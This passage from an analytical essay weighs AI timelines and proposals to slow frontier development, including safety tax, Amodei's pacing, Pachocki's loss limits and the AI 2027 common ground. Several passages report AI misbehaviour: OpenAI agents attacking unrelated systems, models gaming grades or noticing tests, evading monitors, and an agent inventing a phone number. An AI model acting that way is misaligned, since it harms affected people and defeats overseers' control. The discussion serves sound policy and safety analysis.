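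Another reason to prepare for early arrival, according to Delaney, is that a field can switch from short timelines to long ones more easily than the reverse. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2029, researchers can make new plans, whereas people who planned for 2045 cannot recover the lost years if it arrives in 2028. But planning for short timelines first works poorly for projects that need many steps in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some international agreements. If those will be essential in 2040, someone may have to start them now.

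MacAskill and Taylor make the main case against concentrating on early arrival. More time lets people gather resources and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it between two and six times as large. MacAskill and Taylor accept that an AI takeover is probably more likely on short timelines, and that there may be more risk to reduce in that case.

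They also consider how good the future would be if people prevented a takeover, which discussions of timing usually leave out. They worry more about a tiny group seizing power if superintelligence arrives very early, and more about authoritarian governments controlling it if it arrives very late. They estimate that preventing a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Raising both later payoffs in the allocation example by that much moves the tie from 40% to between 46% and 50%.

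They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organizations have had time to hire and train people. They also say that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively focus on timelines of more than ten years.

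The advice to funders is the most convincing part, since it depends mainly on how quickly organizations can grow. The estimates of the future's value are much less reliable. MacAskill's and Taylor's separate figures differ by a factor of three to five, although both rank 2035 highest. They admit that they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had done the exercise on another day.

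Which arrival date to prepare for also depends on how likely researchers are to succeed in each case. Suppose an extra team could raise a 50% chance of avoiding disaster to 55%. If the team shifted the odds by the same proportion elsewhere, it would raise a 5% chance only to about 6%, and a 95% chance only to about 96%. Someone who thinks early superintelligence would almost certainly be disastrous may therefore do more good by preparing for later arrival, where there is a real chance of success. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks late arrival would almost certainly go well may do more good by preparing for early arrival. Delaney describes both arguments, which show how two people can agree about the date and still prefer opposite strategies.

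Working as if only two years remain can also exhaust people. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes this in *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*. People tell her that her strategy, which would take three to six years and bring benefits along the way, shows she isn't taking the danger seriously. Many of them would rather hope for a viral video than do the slow, cooperative work of building protests. *AI Fatigue*, an article in Communications of the ACM, offers a more general explanation for the exhaustion. People can draw on extra mental and physical reserves in a short emergency such as a natural disaster, but AI requires the same effort with no clear end.

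Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork also leads researchers to narrower, less creative approaches and makes them worse at spotting technical dead ends. This is a serious problem in a field that may still need new ideas. In an older essay, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon writes that people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. She suspects that many who are burning themselves out on one approach might contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building general abilities.

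If AGI takes longer than expected, the safety field can lose credibility as well as energy. *What happens if we have another AI winter* warns that critics could call the whole concern a moral panic if AGI has not arrived by 2030, just when researchers have gained time and need people to listen. It still recommends preparing for AGI by 2030. This is consistent because researchers can prepare for an early date without promising the public that AGI will arrive by then.

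### When safety costs most

The stage at which AI is hardest to make safe may matter more than the total time available. Researchers call the extra investment needed to make AI safe as well as capable the "safety tax". Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, proposed treating this tax as varying with capability. At each level of capability, C, developers need a certain level of safety, S, to avert the risk. Both roughly measure how much people have invested so far. S stops rising once somebody makes a discovery that solves the problem permanently, but it keeps rising with C if new abilities keep creating new dangers.

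Three days later, in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI and guessed that the tax peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. Early AGI would struggle to gain power by itself, because it would be hard for it to run a leading AI laboratory in secret and companies could watch for systems that tried to influence them from within. Strong superintelligence would be far more dangerous if it had bad aims, but earlier AI systems might by then have worked out how to make it safe.

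Between those stages, AI would already be dangerous, but people would still lack a reliable theory of how to control it. AI might also have automated capabilities research before safety research, because success in capabilities research is easier to measure. This would raise the tax when developers were least able to bear it. If AI became good at safety research first, the tax would fall.

If developers needed to spend 5% of their research effort on safety for early AGI, 30% for moderate superintelligence and 10% after that, a company that always spent 15% would match the average but provide only half of what the middle stage required. During a fast takeoff, that stage might last only a few months, which is too short to negotiate an agreement to spend more. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends laying political groundwork now and speeding up the development of AI tools that help with safety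 research and cooperation. He would also continue safety work on early AGI, since that risk comes first and nobody can deal with it afterward.

Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident about any of this. The fall after the peak is the more doubtful part, because it assumes AI will become good at judging which directions are safe, but AI has so far improved fastest where answers are easy to check. Irving's phase shift supports the idea of a peak just above human level for a different reason: people can no longer tell whether a model's work is good.

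Developers might be able to limit a high safety tax to a few tasks. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) suggests reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such a system costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of equally sized tasks, total costs rise by 9%, compared with tenfold if it handled every task. Research on methods that seem too slow or expensive for general use would then be more valuable. But somebody has to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance, and a badly aligned system could do harm during a task that looked routine.

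### Problems to leave for later AI

If AI will soon do research far better than people can, some of today's work may be wasted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs dramatically faster, finding more candidates by hand will help only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, since both will probably come late, but they would like at least a few people to develop expertise in them.

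They would not leave problems to later AI if those problems will arise before AI can help with them. For example, AI may be able to distort public debate before it can help govern such uses. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or a company. More powerful AI could not then undo this, because the same group would control it.

Other problems have solutions that will be available only for a limited time. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Negotiating treaties, replacing a head of government and teaching officials what they need to know can all take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.

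An agreement to share power is possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because a country that already has it has no reason to promise to share. Until then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Both could therefore benefit from a binding promise that the winner will share, if they could find a way to enforce it.

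People can also work now to get help from advanced AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data for particular problems and changing procurement rules so that officials can use the best models. Getting this help even a few months sooner could be valuable in an intelligence explosion, because AI could do so much work in that time.

Their argument is strongest for tasks that people must start early on any timeline. Leaving other tasks to AI is risky because no one knows when AI will be able to do them. If AI that can discover drugs arrives in two years, pausing the human search until then would do little harm, but if it takes thirty years, many patients will have died waiting. Some alignment research has to be done before AI can take it over, because that AI must already be trustworthy.

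### Organizations that changed course

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, because it thought superintelligence could arrive that decade. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, more than three years before its July 2027 deadline, so a belief in short timelines was not enough to keep the team going.

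The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long focused on alignment theory. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

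Irving has similar expectations but moved toward theory. He told Reed that full superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, though he accepts that it might take 10 to 20. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit he co-founded to study neglected approaches to alignment, including learning theory, complexity theory and philosophy. He thinks AI can automate theoretical work unusually well because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. Resolution also hopes to find out which methods cannot work, so that companies can abandon them.

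RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is making a similar bet. It wants to define safety precisely and design systems that satisfy the definition, much as cryptographers do for secure communication. It cites a "limited window" as a reason to act now.

Timing alone does not explain why MIRI turned away from theory and Irving turned toward it, since both take very short timelines seriously and want AI development to slow down. They differ more on how much useful research anyone can finish in time. Irving's choice depends on AI doing much of that research, which this year's results in mathematics make more plausible. However, a proof can start from a poor definition of safety, and checking the proof by computer would not reveal this.

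### Irving's warning about waiting

In an October essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He uses the number to convey that fundamental disagreements about AI remain unsettled, and does not claim it is precise. He expects these disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

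According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the essay, Irving thinks AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking computers, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He points out that these are close to abilities companies deliberately train. Someone who doubts AI will soon master robotics or biology could therefore still accept much of his argument.

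In the allocation example, a team that sees a 40% chance of superintelligence arriving early expects 1.8 from either project. If it could learn the date before choosing, it would always pick the right project and get 3. Good information would therefore be worth up to 1.2, which is a strong reason to fund better measurement. But if the team learns the date only when superintelligence arrives, the information is worth nothing to it, and waiting for it means doing neither project.

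Irving's warning applies better to some questions than to others. The next year of data should show whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising, and researchers can change their plans if it does, but evidence from weaker models may never settle how a superhuman system will behave. Irving concludes that governments and companies should pause AI development now. Someone could accept all his claims about uncertainty and still prefer to spend the remaining time on better safeguards, unless a pause would make those safeguards much more likely to work.

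## How the expected pace changes decisions to slow development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company agreed. Critics asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use it to write shared safety rules, and governments to set up capable regulators.

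Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show failures that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

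Amodei is probably right about laboratory work, but his argument applies less well to government. A regulator needs years to hire experts and learn how an industry works, and one that had started in 2023 would now have three years of practice. His argument could also justify waiting forever, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. At some point, developers have to slow down because they expect the next models to be dangerous, and that requires a forecast.

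In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second was a serious incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that a similarly misaligned and more capable group could cause a catastrophe within six to twelve months. Someone who expects slower progress could agree with him about what went wrong but think developers have time to fix it.

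This was a large change of position for Amodei. Earlier in 2026 he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, arguing that powerful AI is fairly simple to build and that authoritarian countries would keep going. On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki had also called for slowing down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

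### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though it is difficult to check whether everyone complies.

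On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government or licensed testers could block a release or stop internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside each company.

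Those three principles would be useful at almost any pace of progress, while the other two address fast progress more directly. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The final principle would set capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

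Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei describes as experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company may use it for safety and security work but not for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve alignment and better protect the model from theft. Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

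### What a waiting period does

A 14-day wait sets a company's research back by much less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 1.7 times as fast. In two weeks with the old model, researchers would do 88% of the work they could have done with the new one, so they would lose less than two days of progress. With the same speedups, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants written into law would set them back by at most about 11 days.

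The wait matters more if AI greatly shortens the time it takes to develop each new model. The table shows how many generations of models a company could complete in a year if it had to wait until each model was allowed to help develop the next before starting work on it.

| Time to develop each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
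| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 3.8 |

With a 90-day wait, a company could complete only about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. In Ord's terms, the rule stops the generation time from shrinking toward zero. A two-week wait is too short to prevent a fast takeoff, since 17 generations a year could still produce enormous change. The rule could appeal to people who disagree about self-improvement, because it would slow development only slightly if AI contributes little to AI research, but much more if AI is about to take over the research.

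The previous model would also improve during the wait, and a company could update one model continuously and say it never had a new one. A law would therefore need to define "significantly more capable", which requires a measure that competing companies accept.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed such a measure in November. Developers would agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AIs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

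*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then current methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will recognize more often that they are being tested. At OpenAI's rate of improvement since February 2026, a developer with a loss of 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months. At OpenAI's earlier rate, the same improvement would take about three years, leaving much more time to decide on a milestone and meet it.

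Choosing the loss limit is partly guesswork. In a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If one company's model has a loss of 0.75 per token and another's predicts the same text equally well using 30% more tokens, the second model's loss is 0.58. Under a simple lower limit of 0.68, only the second company would break the rule. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely solve this problem.

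### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His main objection is that loss does not reflect later training. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

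| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also worries that if companies could not improve pretraining, they might start with smaller models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning. That training has its own alignment problems, including models gaming their grades, which worries Christiano. A limit on pretraining could therefore make models less trustworthy as well as less capable. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

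Companies could also cheat by making a model's measured loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would notice this, but a company might use data that worsens the measured loss more subtly. It could also train the model for some goal other than predicting the next token, which would make it unclear whether the company was cheating.

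Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside companies to check the results. These measurements are closer to the dangers people worry about, but a capability score comes only after a company has built the model, while pretraining loss is available earlier and still gives some idea of how strong the model will be. It is also hard to measure precisely how much AI speeds up research, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

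The two proposals are closer than this argument suggests. Pachocki wrote that limits should depend on loss "and other measurements", and he himself listed advances outside pretraining among the problems. Larsen and colleagues say this problem makes a limit incomplete but not harmful. That answers Kaplan's first objection well but his second only partly, because an incomplete limit can push companies toward the methods it leaves out. Larsen and colleagues think companies could later extend an agreed standard to cover those methods.

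### How much time a limit could gain

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly AI improves when pretraining does not. For 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and used this and the release date to predict the finished model's ECI score. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall.

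If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit on loss could cut the pace of progress to about 52% of its current rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, so a strict limit might return progress to roughly its rate before October 2025. That fits Amodei's remark that "progress will still seem fast" under pacing.

The time gained depends on how far away the danger is. If AI would reach a dangerous level in one year at today's pace, it would take 23 months at 52% of that pace, a gain of 11 months. The table gives the extra time for other cases, including both ends of Ivanov's interval.

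| Time to the dangerous level at today's pace | Gain at 75% of today's pace | Gain at 52% | Gain at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 2 years | 8 months | 22 months | 3.7 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 9.2 years | 18.6 years |

People who expect AI to become dangerous within months want a limit most, but it would gain them the least time. Companies would have to adopt it about 13 months before AI became dangerous to gain even one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for. People who expect the danger to be ten years away would gain much more time, but they have less reason to want a limit now. This is a strong argument for agreeing on a limit early, if one is worth having at all.

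Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to leading companies under a real limit. The companies in the data could improve both pretraining and the training that follows it. Companies that could improve only the later training would put more money and people into it, so ability might grow at more than 52% of the usual pace. But later training might also run out of easy gains without a better base model. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably go on to build smarter AI despite the limit.

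Another problem with a temporary limit is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use in large models. Suppose a limit held growth in ability to 6.9 points for one year when it would otherwise have been 13.3. If a company then lifted the limit and used everything it had learned, its models' ability could jump by 6.4 points, which is almost six months of ordinary progress. Iterative deployment is meant to avoid such jumps. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

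Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worthwhile, because the extra time comes before the jump and companies might relax the limit gradually. They would favor it much more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. That would avoid the jump, but auditors would have to judge what researchers may investigate, which is much more intrusive than measuring a finished model.

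### Acting on a forecast

All these proposals need a rule for when to begin. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

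There is a good case for acting on forecasts, because observation is slow. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, but METR could not publish its assessment until November 2026, so a company that acted only on observed acceleration would have been about a year late. Legislation is slower still. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described politics as moving far more slowly than AI. A rule that companies or legislators agree on in advance can take effect without a new debate.

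Forecasts change quickly, so a pledge to slow development based on them could take effect and lapse within months. Suppose a company had promised to slow down whenever the earliest median among the *AI 2027* forecasters was no more than three years away. It would have slowed down in April 2025, when that median was 2028, and sped up again by November, when the median had moved to 2030. Allowing for some changes in the milestone being forecast, it would have slowed down again in 2026. Research teams could not plan around such a rule, and competitors would soon stop taking it seriously.

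A company's expectations are also harder for outsiders to check than its observations. Anthropic did not have to rely on expectations alone, because METR had published its estimate of a doubled pace five days before the company's announcement. But a company that wanted to avoid slowing down could say that it expected little acceleration. Outsiders could more easily hold a company to its promise if it published a numerical forecast and named the later results that would show the forecast was wrong.

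### The Accord and the Sanders–Casar bill

The American government has addressed the same worry in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the laboratories agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer, and he sees Pachocki's proposal as a way to advance those goals. Companies can adopt standards and evaluators without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. These measures slow development only if someone uses their findings to delay a model.

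The case for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, depends much more on how quickly AI is expected to advance. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on superintelligence alone would restrict almost nothing today, because nobody can build it yet. The pause and the ban on precursors would immediately restrict a great deal of development, so they make sense only if superintelligence is near or if current systems are already too dangerous. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

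That month Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This resembles Amodei's speed limit, but a company could comply with the speed limit by waiting, whereas a ban would require Congress to decide how much help from AI is too much. In August, AI was already completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. A ban that allowed this might not prevent the acceleration that METR measured, and one that forbade it would require Anthropic to undo changes it had already made.

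### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that AI companies should not design the rules for their own industry. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. Amodei also wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would give Anthropic an advantage over competitors.

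Karpf expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much as they do will depend on money from people with a stake in the company. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

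Amodei's November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism. Amodei calls for legislation, and the testers he proposes could block both releases and internal training. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. But Anthropic could still redact much of METR's evidence, and no law yet limits that power. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to the voluntary arrangement than to the law Amodei wants. Even with a law, Congress would need advice from people who do not hope to work for the AI companies.

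Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because a company can lose customers by waiting. Yet Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the loss would be serious. If only the most careful company slows down, the others can also overtake it. Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh, but none of them had to delay a model to do so.

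### Racing China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with that essay, and Parekh says the American government then called it a hoax. A common objection to any slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. He says the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

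If the United States slows down alone, it can gain only as much time as its lead before China catches up. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China closes half a month of the gap every month and catches up after 18 months. By then, the American companies have made nine months of progress, so they have gained nine extra months, the length of their lead. A gentler slowdown would spread the same nine months over a longer period. The one or two extra years that Amodei wants would therefore use up a lead of six to twelve months, unless something else changed.

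Amodei's plan depends on the United States continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the US lead, while also seeking cooperation with China on AI safety. The restrictions make cooperation harder, since China has less reason to work with a country that is trying to hold it back, and it has already dismissed the September call for a slowdown. Amodei does point to White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat if they had fewer American advances to learn from.

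The argument that slowing down would let China win the AI race also depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. A nine-month lead matters a great deal if self-improvement turns it into an overwhelming advantage. If AI takes decades to spread through economies and armies, nine months matter little, and the country that adopts AI well will probably gain more than the country that invents each model first. It is therefore hard to argue both that slowing down is unnecessary because AI is normal technology and that it is too dangerous because China would win everything.

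People who expect superintelligence soon can reasonably fear losing the race to another country, but what they conclude about slowing down depends on whether the winner could control what it built. If neither country could, arriving first would only bring disaster sooner. If only the more careful country could, its lead would be valuable both for staying ahead and for giving it time to work on safety. Supporters of an international halt accept that it would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but they think these drawbacks are smaller than the danger of continuing.

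### If AI is normal technology

If AI is beneficial and controllable, delaying it does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a year's delay in AI meant a year's delay in such cures, many people would die waiting. The harm is smaller if clinical trials and slow adoption are the main bottlenecks, because hospitals and companies could spend the year putting existing models to better use. Treatments that depend on future models would still arrive later.

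Besides the delay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown prevents a loss of 20 if dangerous self-improvement is near and causes a loss of 1 if it is not. The slowdown is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 5% (1/21). If the slowdown also leaves a few companies in permanent control of AI, it might cause a loss of 10 instead of 1, and the chance of danger would have to exceed 33% (10/30). Two people who both put the chance at 20% could therefore disagree about the slowdown if one expects a short delay and the other expects permanent restrictions.

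A slowdown can be designed to bring its losses closer to the lower figure. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most developers and open-weight models for now. But open-weight models are only months behind, so a fixed threshold of ability would soon cover them too, and their developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid this, but it would exempt next year's open models even if they could do everything that made this year's best models seem dangerous.

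## Plans that both sides can accept

Disputes about slowing AI down can make the two sides look further apart than they are. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended, as did Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years over two days and were surprised to find none.

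Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and both teams revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, about why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find. The joint essay lists existing points of agreement rather than proposing a middle ground. It covers what both teams already believed about the years up to 2029 and which policies they would support without resolving their other disagreements.

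### What the two teams agreed on

Most of the shared predictions assume that strong AGI has not yet arrived. Until it does, both teams expected AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one part of a job, people move to another part, and the tasks AI still can't do limit the pace. They applied this to AI research too, expecting it to speed up, but not dramatically.

Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely". In early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with humans still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. By 2027 or 2028, AI might beat the best human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris as reliably as a human travel agent, who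 may pick an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book one to London by mistake.

Both teams considered alignment unsolved and supported research on it. They also wanted controls that would work if that research failed, so they thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They agreed that today's systems should not have autonomous control of data centers, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors examine models during and after training, and they wanted governments to hire enough technical experts to follow the industry. Both teams thought improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous, and wanted governments to watch for it.

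The two sides support some of these policies for different reasons. Kokotajlo's team expects controls such as monitoring to fail against superhuman AI. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, it therefore sees these controls mainly as a way to protect people until someone solves alignment.

### The predictions after one year

The prediction about science has been the least accurate. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. In late November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory that same week, five hours apart.

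Whether the prediction has failed depends on what "independently" means. If an AI must also choose the question, the prediction may still hold, since people set these problems. If it only has to find the decisive ideas without human help, the prediction failed in mathematics more than two years early. Both teams made the prediction, so neither has clearly won, but the error favors the imminent view. At the start of the year, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Partly because of results like these, he now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

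AI has done much worse at research whose results a computer cannot check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

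The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored only two out of six and one out of six. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When AI reviewers criticized the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

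This result supports the gradual view, but it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the test, had publicly taken a position that the result supports. Developers have since released stronger models.

The prediction about everyday mistakes looks sound so far. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, and development cost only $25 in computing. But a person had to step in when the agent forgot where to find some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review. It also spent about $975 repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished the review. Both teams expected this mix of skill and carelessness, so the result doesn't favor either team's view,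 and a single attempt cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

Benchmarks are also saturating, as predicted. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 a Google model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorization. This again favors neither side, because both expected high scores. They disagree about how much those scores reveal about real work.

The evidence on the speed of AI research tends to support the imminent view. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled surprised even Kokotajlo's team. The essay did not define "dramatic", so a doubling may or may not count.

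Employment in software is slight evidence for the other side. Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies have released software moderately faster but still need engineers. Both teams expected people to move to new tasks in this way before strong AGI. Narayanan expects this to continue even if AI can do every task people can specify.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

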